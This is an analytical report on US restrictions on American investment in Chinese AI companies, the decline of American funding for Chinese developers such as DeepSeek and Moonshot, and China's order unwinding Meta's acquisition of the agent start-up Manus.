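China has plenty of capital, so the case for these limits depends on what American investors provide besides money. Biden (2023) called these contributions "intangible benefits" in *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, the executive order that began the programme. They include prestige, help with management, introductions to other investors and possible recruits, access to markets, and easier fundraising later.

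A Chinese state fund could replace an American investor's money more easily than its reputation or experience. An engineer or later investor choosing between two Beijing start-ups may prefer the one with a famous Californian backer. A partner at the Californian fund may also have watched a dozen companies grow from ten employees to 500, and can warn the founders about common mistakes.

The worry is that American backers speed up a Chinese company's own work, even without transferring any American trade secrets, and that the Chinese state then uses the results. The second part of that worry rests on the order's description of a deliberate Chinese effort to remove barriers between civilian and military industry. The order does not estimate how much faster a company develops with American backing.

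### Who must comply, and for which deals

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) turned the order into detailed rules. They apply to American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States.

An American company must also take all reasonable steps to stop foreign businesses it controls from making banned investments, and must report any notifiable investments they make. An American executive at a foreign fund may not approve a deal that would be illegal for an American investor. The executive can avoid a violation by staying out of the decision, the paperwork and the negotiations.

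A company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated, headquartered or mainly run in China, Hong Kong or Macau, or if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. A company elsewhere also counts if it holds stakes in Chinese AI, chip or quantum businesses that account for more than half of its revenue, profit or spending.

The rules cover purchases of shares, convertible debt, joint ventures, new operations in China, and loans that come with a board seat or a share of profits. They also cover some stakes in foreign funds that are likely to invest in these Chinese industries. The rules do not cover ordinary loans or sales, although export controls may apply to what an American company sells.

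Several kinds of investment are exempt:

- listed shares and registered funds such as index funds, provided the investor gets no more than standard minority protections
- a limited partner's stake in a fund (a stake with no role in running it) of up to $2 million, or of any size if the fund promises by contract not to use the money for covered deals
- payments promised in a binding agreement before the rules took effect
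- shares or options that an employee receives as pay

The exemption for listed shares fits the theory behind the order. Someone who buys shares on an exchange usually pays another shareholder, not the company, and doesn't advise the managers. An active stock market still helps a developer somewhat, because early backers are more willing to invest if they can sell later.

The exemption for employees is harder to reconcile with the theory. An American engineer can join a Beijing developer and accept shares in it without breaking these rules, even though an experienced engineer probably brings more know-how than most investors.

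### The tests for AI

The 2025 rules sort AI developers by the purpose of their systems and by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The proposed rule would remove these distinctions.

| What the Chinese company develops | Rules since January 2025 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI designed only for, or that the company intends for, military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Banned | Banned |
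| A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Banned | Banned |
| A model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequences | Banned | Banned |
| Any other model trained with more than 10²³ operations | Report | Banned |
| AI designed for military or surveillance use among other uses, without the company intending that use | Report | Banned |
| AI that the company intends for cyber security, digital forensics or controlling robots | Report | Banned |
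| Any other AI | No duty | Banned |

A deal that American investors would otherwise only have to report is banned if the company is on certain government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List of companies under export restrictions. The department added Zhipu, a Beijing model developer, to that list in January 2025, so Americans may not buy a private stake in it, however little compute it uses.

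An investor can estimate training compute with a common rule of thumb:

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. A model with 7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, passes 10²³ operations after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. One with 100 billion parameters passes 10²⁵ after about 17 trillion. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate.

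DeepSeek's V3, released a week before the rules took effect, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the level at which the rules ban investment. V3 was one of the best open-weight models at the time. Under the compute test, Americans could still have invested in DeepSeek in January 2025, as long as they reported the deal.

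### One deal under the current rules

Suppose a Californian venture fund pays $20 million for a tenth of a Beijing start-up and a seat on its board. The start-up sells a customer service assistant, has no military or police customers and is not on any of the government lists. Its largest model has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which took 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The fund may invest but must report the deal.

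If the deal closes on 1 March, the fund has until 31 March to file. It must describe the price, its stake and board seat, the start-up's owners, and the known uses and users of the start-up's products. The Treasury may ask questions or only acknowledge the filing. It can't force the fund to sell a properly reported investment, as it can with a banned one, so reporting doesn't delay the start-up. Officials learn where American money is going, which may help them write later rules.

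The deal would be illegal if the start-up had trained the same model mainly on DNA and protein sequences, because 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations is over the lower limit that applies to models trained mainly on biological data. It would also be illegal if the start-up intended to sell the model for mass surveillance.

Suppose a year later the start-up trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The rules restrict new deals without ending existing relationships, so the fund can't buy shares in the next private round, but it can keep those it has, and its director can go on advising the company.

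The fund must also make a reasonable effort to check the facts. It might ask the start-up for its training records, get written assurances and compare them with published information. Evasive answers count as a warning sign. If the fund makes a banned investment, the civil penalty can reach $40 million, twice the value of the deal. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### The COINS Act

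The programme at first depended on an executive order and a national emergency that the president had to renew every year, so a new president could have ended it. Congress put it into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill.

At first, lawyers did not expect the Act to change much. The law firm Covington (2025) called the expansion modest and saw bipartisan agreement that the limits should not rest on executive action alone. Freshfields, another firm, noted that Congress had not adopted much broader proposals.

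The COINS Act extended the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to Venezuela while Nicolás Maduro remained in power, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). Pillsbury lists supercomputing and hypersonic systems among the sectors added. The Act also gave the president the power to impose sanctions on the foreign companies concerned.

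Congress authorised $150 million for the Treasury in each of the next two fiscal years, which Clifford Chance (2025) took as a sign that the department would have substantial resources. In 2024 the Treasury had expected personnel to cost less than $2 million that fiscal year.

The Act's most important provision for AI gave the Treasury discretion to set the technical limits for banned investments. Ten months later, the department proposed banning AI investments without setting any technical limits.

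### The rule proposed in October 2026

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), published on 22 October, is still a proposal. Comments close on 7 December 2026, and the Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The 2025 rules apply until then, and the final rule may differ from the proposal.

The proposal would ban investment in any covered company that develops a "super intelligence system", the department's new name for an AI system. The definition is much broader than the name suggests. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), it includes anything that runs on a model, from software agents to industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

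The proposal would also cover more companies outside China. A company registered in Singapore or the Cayman Islands would be covered if a Chinese citizen, company or government body could direct its management, whether through votes, a contract or other means, or if its main business activities were in China, wherever it was headquartered. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury wants to avoid the difficulty it had justifying a review of the American fund Benchmark's stake in Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore.

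American executives at foreign companies would have to report any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. At present they only have to stay out of banned deals. The new duty would matter mostly for less advanced chips and similar technology, since deals with AI developers would be banned.

Under the proposal, the Treasury would ban an otherwise reportable deal if the target or any of its affiliates were on the Pentagon's 1260H list, which names companies the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Other lists already have this effect. The proposal would also ban investment in Chinese companies that make high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, or optical parts for data centres.

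ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reports that the ban would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. Americans could therefore still buy shares in a Chinese developer once it was listed on a stock exchange.

### A hundred reports and one fine

The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks, entrepreneurs and others. That is about 57 a year for AI and semiconductors together. The department had counted an average of 106 American investments a year in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies between 2021 and 2023, which it considered a minimum.

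The lower number does not show that the rules cut investment by half. The earlier figure includes deals that would now be banned, exempt or too minor to report. American investment in China might also have fallen for other reasons, and some investors may have failed to file. The count also leaves out deals that the rules prevented, because an investor who gives up on a banned deal doesn't file anything. The notifications do show that Americans have continued to make reportable investments in these industries.

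The Treasury has announced one penalty. In July 2026 it fined Amidi, an American company, $200,000 for not reporting a subsidiary's $92,478 investment in Noematrix, a Chinese AI and robotics company. It announced the fine on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026). The fine could be more than twice the investment because the legal maximum is twice the transaction's value or $250,000, adjusted for inflation, whichever is higher.

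Under the proposed rule, an investment like Amidi's would probably be illegal even if the company reported it.

There may have been only one fine because most investors comply, because the Treasury misses most violations, or because investigations take longer than the programme has existed. The Treasury says it has been watching deals that were potentially banned or unreported, but it has not published how many it found. The Amidi case shows that the Treasury will act over a small sum and a missing form, so larger investors have reason to expect scrutiny. Blocking $92,478 would hardly have slowed a robotics company, unless the subsidiary also brought valuable contacts.

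### Arguments for a flat ban

Compute is a poor measure of what a model can do, and it gets worse as training methods improve. If a developer learns to build the same model with half the operations, the model can fall below the threshold without losing any capability. Rhodium Group explains the change by saying that AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify advanced models.

Another weakness of the threshold is that it takes effect late, whereas a flat ban would apply from the first funding round. The contacts and advice that Biden's order describes probably matter most to a young company, which is unlikely to have trained a model with 10²⁵ operations yet. The 2025 rules allow American investors to help it grow, then exclude new ones once it is large enough to attract Chinese money and staff by itself.

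It would also be easier to apply to an obvious AI developer. Investors would not have to rely on a start-up's account of its training runs, which the start-up has a reason to understate, and officials would not have to decide whether a general-purpose model was "intended" for military use. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can".

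### Cost, scope and foreign rivals

In 2024, the Treasury rejected a ban on investment in China's whole AI sector. It expected such a ban to have a significantly greater economic impact than the rule it chose, and it wanted to leave out commercial systems that weren't likely to have security consequences.

The Treasury Department estimated that complying with the 2025 rules would cost investors between $4.2 million and $9.2 million a year, assuming 318 deals. That is roughly $13,000 to $29,000 per deal, which is trivial for a $20 million investment but up to 31% of one the size of Amidi's. One commenter thought the true impact would be at least ten times greater. The estimate excludes profits that investors lose when they have to give up a deal.

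In *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), WilmerHale expects the new proposal to increase the burden on investors, funds and banks with business in China. A flat ban removes the need to measure compute, but investors would have to decide what counts as an AI system and who really directs a company. The ban might cover a Chinese carmaker that writes its own driving software. It might also cover a Toronto start-up whose chief executive is a Chinese citizen, even if all its staff and customers are in Canada. If American funds avoid Chinese founders abroad to be safe, the ban could discourage the people whose departure deprives China of talent.

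A flat ban would also end most reporting on AI deals, because investors don't file notifications for prohibited investments. The government would lose much of the information about mid-sized Chinese developers that the 2025 rules were meant to collect.

The most serious objection to the ban as a way to slow Chinese AI is that other investors can take the Americans' place. The U.S. Department of the Treasury accepted in 2024 that this might happen, including with investors from countries that are not American allies, but did not try to estimate how often. If a Gulf fund replaces a $20 million American investment within a month, the funding gap barely delays the start-up, but it may still lose introductions to American customers, recruits and later investors. How much the ban delays a developer therefore depends on whether those contacts matter more than the cash, and whether founders can find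 similar ones elsewhere.

### Have other countries followed?

American allies have mostly studied the problem without banning investments. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that EU governments review their investors' deals abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, going back to 2021. The recommendation did not stop any deal. In October 2026 Rhodium Group reported that European companies were still unrestricted in Chinese biotechnology, and that the Treasury was concerned this put American drug companies at a disadvantage.

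Japan's foreign exchange law has long required advance notice of outward investment in a few industries, such as weapons, but Japan had not added AI by the end of 2025. Britain has no separate programme for outward investment, although ministers can use the National Security and Investment Act to stop some transfers of technology abroad, as they did when they blocked the University of Manchester from licensing technology to a Chinese company.

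Taiwan has controlled outbound investment for much longer than the United States. Its companies need government approval to invest in mainland China, and the government limits which chipmaking technology they may take there. These controls have a wider purpose than slowing AI, since Taiwan also wants to avoid depending economically on a government that claims its territory.

The American rules give allies an incentive to adopt similar limits. The Treasury can exempt certain investments involving a country that addresses the same risks itself, which would make it easier for American investors to work with that country's companies. Some commenters objected that this would favour foreign competitors unless their countries' rules were equally strict. Rhodium Group expects Washington to also press partners more directly to adopt matching controls, using the economic security provisions in its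 recent trade deals.

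## Has the loss of American capital held back Chinese AI developers?

American investors had largely stopped funding Chinese start-ups before January 2025, when the United States first banned some AI deals. In 2026 a single Chinese developer, DeepSeek, raised about as much as all of China's AI start-ups had raised in 2021, their best year, and its main backers were Chinese. If losing American investors hurt any companies, it was probably younger ones that needed a well-known first backer more than cash.

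### How much American money there was

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, found in data from Crunchbase that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals with 251 Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. Those deals made up 17% of all deals in Chinese AI companies over the period. Of the 401, 91% were at the venture stage.

Deals with American investors raised $40.2 billion, 37% of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised. Nobody knows how much of the $40.2 billion was American, because if an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, the whole $100 million counts. Some of the investors could offer technical contacts as well as money. The investment arms of the American chip companies Qualcomm and Intel joined 13 and 11 deals, according to South China Morning Post's *US investors poured billions into Chinese AI firms*.

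CNAS's *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023) gives a later count, running to 2023, of 760 deals worth $40.29 billion. It covers two more years and includes 359 more deals than the earlier count but almost no more money, so the two counts probably used different methods.

In *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), the data company PitchBook finds a much smaller foreign role. Deals with any foreign investor peaked at 9% to 10% of Chinese AI venture funding between 2018 and 2021, fell to 3.7% in 2023 and recovered to 7.1% in 2025. PitchBook's figures may be lower than CSET's because it defines AI companies more broadly or treats the Chinese arms of American firms as domestic. In the first months of 2026, deals with foreign investors jumped to 21.6% of funding but made up only 2.9% of all deals, so a few large rounds must account for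 most of that money.

### Why American investors left

American venture investment in China peaked at $14.4 billion in 2018 and fell to $1.27 billion in 2022, according to Rhodium Group's *Big Strides in a Small Yard* (2023). This 91% drop came before President Biden signed the order on outbound investment in August 2023. The Wire China reported that American venture and private equity firms raised no new funds focused on China in 2022.

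American investment in Chinese start-ups continued to decline. S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024) counts the full value of every round that an American venture firm joined. That total fell from $8.26 billion in 2022 to $3.93 billion in 2023, and was $280 million in the first quarter of 2024. About half of the 2023 total was one $2 billion round for the fashion retailer Shein. By early 2025, American investors supplied less than 2% of Chinese start-up funding, down from over 20% in 2017 and 2018, according to China Innovation Watch.

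The 2025 rules can't have caused a fall in American investment that was nearly complete when they took effect, though investors may have anticipated them. Rhodium Group blames political friction and regulatory scrutiny for much of the decline, and found that some large venture firms had given up new Chinese deals to protect their reputations. Firms that stayed increasingly avoided sensitive fields such as chips and quantum computing.

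China's government also drove investors away. In November 2020 it halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group, and in 2021 it began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi days after Didi listed in New York. Venture funds make most of their money when a company lists or someone buys it, so these decisions made Chinese start-ups riskier to invest in. Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou (2024), in *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment*, found that a Chinese law passed in 2016 had already significantly reduced venture investment.

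Exits from Chinese AI companies then fell sharply. Tng and George put the value of listings and sales at $75.1 billion in 2021 and $8.3 billion in 2023, although one video company, Kuaishou, accounted for much of the 2021 figure. *China's venture capital collapse* (Axios, 2024) reported that Chinese funds that invest in yuan also cut back. American law doesn't bind those funds, so something else must have deterred them, most likely the slow economy and the lack of exits.

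The 2025 rules probably discouraged some of the remaining American investment. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes institutions that supply capital passing the pressure on to the funds that invest it.

Since April 2026, the Chinese government has also been restricting American investment in the country's AI companies. Regulators told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American money unless the government approved it, according to Shopifreaks' *China is restricting top AI firms including Moonshot, StepFun, and ByteDance* (2026). Even if the United States dropped its own rules, these companies could not freely accept American investment.

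### Sequoia becomes HongShan

Sequoia Capital, the Californian firm that backed Apple and Google early on, announced in June 2023 that it would separate from its Chinese arm. The arm became HongShan, an independent company with the same leadership, staff and investments. It had raised about $9 billion in 2022, partly from American institutions.

HongShan later backed Moonshot and MiniMax, two of the main Chinese model developers. The companies' founders therefore lost a formal link to California but could still get advice from investors who had worked for years at an American firm. Some American money presumably reached the companies too, through commitments institutions had made to HongShan's funds before the split.

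### Who funds the main developers now

DeepSeek never depended on American venture capital. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, until 2026. It then raised more than $7 billion in its first outside round, to which Liang himself contributed a controlling share, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026).

A second round followed within months. DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan but raised about 105.5 billion (nearly $16 billion) because so many investors wanted to take part. The company was valued at about $92 billion, according to company records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL each supplied about 9.6% of the money, and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile supplied about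 7.7%.

| | DeepSeek | Moonshot | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' own money | Nearly everything until 2026 | Small | Small | Small |
| Large Chinese companies | Tencent, CATL | Alibaba, Tencent | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan | Alibaba, Tencent, miHoYo |
| State money | China Mobile, China Telecom | Not among its early lead investors | Several city funds | Not among its largest backers |
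| Gulf investors | None named | None named | Saudi Aramco's venture arm | Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund, at the listing |
| Stock market | Not listed | Not listed by April 2026 | Hong Kong, January 2026, raising $559 million | Hong Kong, January 2026, raising $619 million |

Of Moonshot's investors, Alibaba has come closest to the role Microsoft played for OpenAI. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company. Moonshot's value rose from $2.5 billion in February 2024 to $10 billion in January 2026, according to Tng and George.

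State investors joined more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than ten per year before 2018. Many use "guidance funds", which Luong (2024) explains in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. A government body sets a target size for the fund and contributes 20% to 30%, hoping to attract private investors, but the other investors are often state companies and state banks. Luong describes a good deal of waste and corruption. Many regions set up AI funds although they had few AI companies to invest in.

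In a November 2026 report, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's China committee describe leading Chinese developers as sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

Americans can still buy Zhipu and MiniMax shares listed in Hong Kong, although most of that money goes to the shareholders who sell them rather than to the companies. Four Chinese AI and chip companies listed in Hong Kong within eight days in January 2026 and together raised $2.4 billion, so investors were regaining the exits they had missed since 2021.

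### Money or chips?

Chinese developers still have far less money than their American rivals. Between January and May 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $95 billion over two rounds and xAI $20 billion, according to Funds Society. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion over two rounds.

The investment that China lost looks small beside those figures, especially since even the 2018 peak of $14.4 billion covered every kind of start-up, not just AI. But this comparison probably understates the loss from the political split, because investors everywhere now put far more into AI than they did in 2018. If a tenth of the $237 billion raised by the three American developers had gone to China instead, it would have matched everything DeepSeek raised in 2026. Without restrictions on either side, some American funds would surely have wanted a share of DeepSeek.

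More money would have helped Chinese developers only if it could have bought what they lacked. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the embargo on advanced chips was. He also described a team trained almost entirely in China, which suggests he was not worried about a shortage of people. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having used less computing in training than the leading closed models. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing and left little for research.

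The chip shortage is well documented, although Chinese developers also have a reason to blame it, since complaining puts pressure on Washington to sell them more chips. Money can't fully make up for the shortage while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. It helps somewhat, because a richer developer can rent data centres abroad, pay more for scarce domestic chips or outbid a competitor. Outbidding another Chinese company, however, doesn't give China any more chips.

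Two years later, Liang decided to raise $23 billion, which by then he could get in China. The decision suggests that money had begun to matter more, perhaps because DeepSeek wanted to build its own data centres or keep staff whom rivals were trying to hire.

Chinese models haven't fallen visibly further behind American ones. The US government's testers put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026. In September an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Committee on Homeland Security concluded that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in cyber security.

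If the loss of American capital had slowed the leading Chinese developers a lot, their gap with American developers should have widened after investment collapsed in 2022. Epoch AI's index shows no steady widening, and the gap has averaged seven months since 2023. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the House investigators think that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities copied from American models, and this copying could have hidden a slowdown.

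### Did the contacts matter more than the cash?

Emily Weinstein, who wrote the CSET study with Ngor Luong, thought Chinese AI companies would find money with or without American investors. In KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, she argued that the real benefit of American investment was that naming a backer like Intel attracts other investors. American officials also worried that start-ups might gain access to the technical experts who advise American funds, according to The China Project's *Chinese tech will lose more than money* (2023).

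Some evidence suggests that Chinese start-ups miss this help. Science|Business' *China is turning away from a private-led system* credits foreign venture firms with giving the first generation of large Chinese start-ups invaluable advice on growth, and links the decline in foreign investment to new ones appearing more slowly. By 2024 about two Chinese start-ups a month were reaching a valuation of $1 billion, 40% of the American rate. Advice should matter most to young companies, and early-stage funding for Chinese AI companies fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, while later-stage funding held up better.

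Both trends have other possible causes, including the weak economy and the shortage of exits. A 2013 study by Humphery-Jenner and Suchard, summarised in the survey *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021), found that foreign venture firms did not raise Chinese companies' overall chance of success. The study long predates large language models, but it is evidence against the idea that foreign advice is generally decisive. DeepSeek is further evidence, since it became China's best-known developer without any venture backer.

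DeepSeek is an unusual case, though, because few founders own a successful hedge fund. A researcher with a good idea and no money might have found a Californian backer in 2018 but no backer at all in 2023. Comparisons of today's models leave out companies that never started, so the surviving developers would look healthy even if the loss of American investors had kept several promising ones from starting.

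Some contacts have also outlasted the investments. American venture capitalists still make trips of several weeks to meet Chinese founders, according to The Information's *Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures Visit China as Country's AI Prowess Rises*. These visitors can offer introductions and opinions, but they have less reason than shareholders to help a founder who runs into trouble.

### How could anyone measure the effect?

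Researchers studied foreign investment in American start-ups by comparing a restricted industry with an unrestricted one, before and after the rules changed. The same method could easily give the wrong answer for the 2025 rules, because DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the month the rules took effect, and made investors everywhere more interested in Chinese AI. Suppose funding for Chinese AI start-ups rises from 100 to 130 after that month, while funding for other software falls from 100 to 90. The comparison would imply that the American ban raised AI funding by 40, even if the interest in R1 caused the increase.

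Nobody appears to have published a test of how the outbound rules affected Chinese AI companies. Two studies of related questions give some idea of what such a test might find.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technology fields affected by American restrictions with unaffected fields. In the affected fields, American companies' patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% relative to the others. Chinese inventors' applications at home did not fall significantly, which suggests that the restrictions reduced the flow of American technology into China without clearly reducing Chinese research. But the study covers American technology restrictions in general, so it can't isolate the effect of losing American investors.

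*Coming to the Rescue* finds that Chinese government venture funds kept investing at the same rate during the US–China trade war, and gave more follow-on money to technology start-ups that the trade war had hit. Start-ups in places with more government venture capital also responded by filing more patents. State money can apparently replace some of what private investors withdraw, although the 2021 survey cites evidence that companies do worse when their backer is wholly government-owned.

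A better test would compare AI start-ups that had an American investor before 2021 with start-ups of the same age and in the same field that had only Chinese investors. If American contacts mattered, the first group should have had more trouble raising later rounds, hiring and releasing competitive models once the Americans left. The Sequoia split allows a narrower version of this test, because it changed the position of Sequoia's Chinese companies on a known date while similar companies with other backers carried on as before.

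The flat ban that the Treasury proposed in October 2026 would give researchers another chance to study the effect of losing American capital. It would newly restrict investment in the smaller developers while changing little for those already under a ban, so researchers could compare the two groups. But few American investments would be left to remove, and researchers would have to exclude any company that Beijing had already told to refuse American investment.

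## What did China's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus achieve?

In April 2026 China ordered Meta to give up Manus, a start-up whose AI agent carries out tasks such as coding and market research. Meta had owned it for just under four months. Manus now again belongs to its founders and mainly Chinese investors, and is hiring in Beijing. But Meta had released its own agent by September, and there is no public record of how much Meta's engineers had learned from Manus.

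### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, in 2022. According to *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), its first product was a browser extension that offered several AI models through one interface. The company launched Manus in March 2025, and videos of the agent doing long tasks spread quickly. The next month Benchmark, a Californian venture fund, led a $75 million round that reportedly valued the company at about $500 million.

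The US Treasury then examined whether Benchmark should have reported the investment under the outbound rules that had taken effect in January. Semafor reported that Benchmark's lawyers had cleared the deal, partly because Manus ran on other companies' models and did not train its own. The Treasury has not announced a penalty.

Manus shut its Chinese offices in July 2025, and its parent company re-registered in Singapore. According to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026), the move got around both American limits on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. It also involved layoffs in China (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). Chinese media reported at the time that about 40 of the roughly 120 employees there would move to Singapore.

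Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025, reportedly for at least $2 billion. It promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. In January, China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). During the inquiry, the authorities reportedly barred founders from leaving the country.

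On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, prohibited the foreign purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it. Its statement was one sentence long, did not name Meta and gave no reasons, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law".

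### China's security review

The NDRC acted under the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, which took effect in 2021. The agency handles the reviews day to day and leads the system jointly with the commerce ministry. Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, explains the system in *The Meta-Manus deal*.

The Measures cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China, whether the investor starts a business, buys shares or assets, or buys through a stock exchange. Investors must file before they invest in anything related to the military. They must also file if they would gain actual control of a company in another important sector. Those sectors include information technology, internet services and "key technologies", so officials can review an AI company even though the list doesn't mention AI. An investor has control if it has any of the following:

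- more than half of the shares
- fewer shares, but enough votes to influence shareholder or board decisions materially
- some other way to materially influence the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology

Unlike the American test for small stakes, China's test covers only what the investor can influence, not what it would learn. Going by its wording, a foreign fund that only listened at a Beijing developer's board meetings could learn a lot without having to file.

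A review has up to three stages, lasting 15, 30 and 60 working days, or about five months in total, and officials can extend the last one. They can approve the deal, approve it with conditions or prohibit it. If the deal has already closed, they can order the buyer to sell the shares or assets and return things to how they were before the deal. Chinese law makes the decision final, so Meta had no ordinary appeal.

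Officials can also review a deal that nobody filed. Meta's purchase of Manus was the first completed deal that they ordered undone under the Measures, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The law firm says officials would have preferred the Measures because export controls and data rules could have restricted what left China, but not changed who owned Manus. Competition law might have changed the ownership, but the regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasoning.

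### Why moving to Singapore did not help

Manus was legally a Singaporean company when Meta bought it. Zhou explains that Chinese regulators generally care less about where a holding company is registered than about where its technology, people and data come from. Manus's founders were Chinese, and its engineers had built most of the product in Beijing and Wuhan before the move to Singapore. O'Melveny points out that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which avoided the question of which legal entity Meta had bought.

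The state broadcaster CCTV interpreted the order as a ban on improper "bath-style" moves abroad, in which a company washes off its Chinese identity, according to *消息称 Meta 已完成与 Manus 运营分离* (杨, 2026). The NDRC has not published its reasons, so this is an interpretation, as are the lawyers' explanations.

Meta's reasons for obeying are less obvious, since a Chinese agency cannot enforce an order in California or Singapore by itself. Meta may have wanted to protect its revenue from advertisers based in China, which was about $18 billion in 2024, or roughly 11% of its total. If the reports of travel bans were right, it also owned a company whose leaders could not leave China. Meta has not said whether either consideration mattered. A buyer would have had much less reason to comply if it had no Chinese customers and the founders of the company it was acquiring had all left China for good.

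### What Meta gave back

Undoing the deal took about four months. By June, Manus's staff had moved into Meta's Singapore office and Meta had paid earlier investors, including Tencent, according to 凤凰网's *Meta开始撤销收购Manus* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. At the start of June, Meta cut Manus off from its internal data systems and stopped its employees from using Manus for internal projects, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). Manus resumed operating independently under its original founders on 1 September.

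| What Meta had acquired | What happened to it | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Returned to the founders and mainly Chinese investors | The final price and each owner's share |
| Data shared between the companies | Meta ended the sharing in June | Whether Meta kept copies of anything |
| Users' data since the purchase | Manus announced that it would delete some of it in August | Which users and which countries' rules this concerned |
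| Staff | Manus left Meta with its founders in charge | Whether any engineers stayed at Meta |
| Software and methods | No public account | Whether Meta had to delete code or accept an audit |

The data deletion covered only what certain users had generated since 29 December, and China Daily reported that they could back up their data first and restore it two days later. Manus probably wanted to keep records from the period of Meta's ownership separate rather than lose them. Its notice concerned data in Manus accounts and doesn't show what Meta's own systems still held.

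Several groups explored buying Manus back, including its founders, who considered raising about $1 billion. In June, reports emerged that Tencent, HongShan and the Beijing fund ZhenFund planned to buy back shares at the price Meta had paid, according to 凤凰网's *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局* (2026). Tencent took over Benchmark's stake and became the largest outside institutional investor, according to earlier reports cited in 虎嗅网's *Manus完成超5亿美元融资，估值40亿美元，宣布重返北京大规模招聘* (2026).

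On 8 October Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million from those three investors and two new ones, Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. The round reportedly valued Manus at $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid. If Meta did sell at the original price, it got its money back but missed a large gain.

*Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026) reported that the parent announced the round under the name of its Beijing company. The same day, the parent advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing, and it is preparing a product for the Chinese market, which it had left the year before. On 30 November, Xiao registered another software company in Beijing, with capital of 1,000 yuan and himself as sole owner, according to *Manus创始人在北京成立蝴蝶新生科技公司* (东方财富网, 2026). The registration could be part of a restructuring that Manus is reportedly considering before a Hong Kong listing, but no public statement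 links the two.

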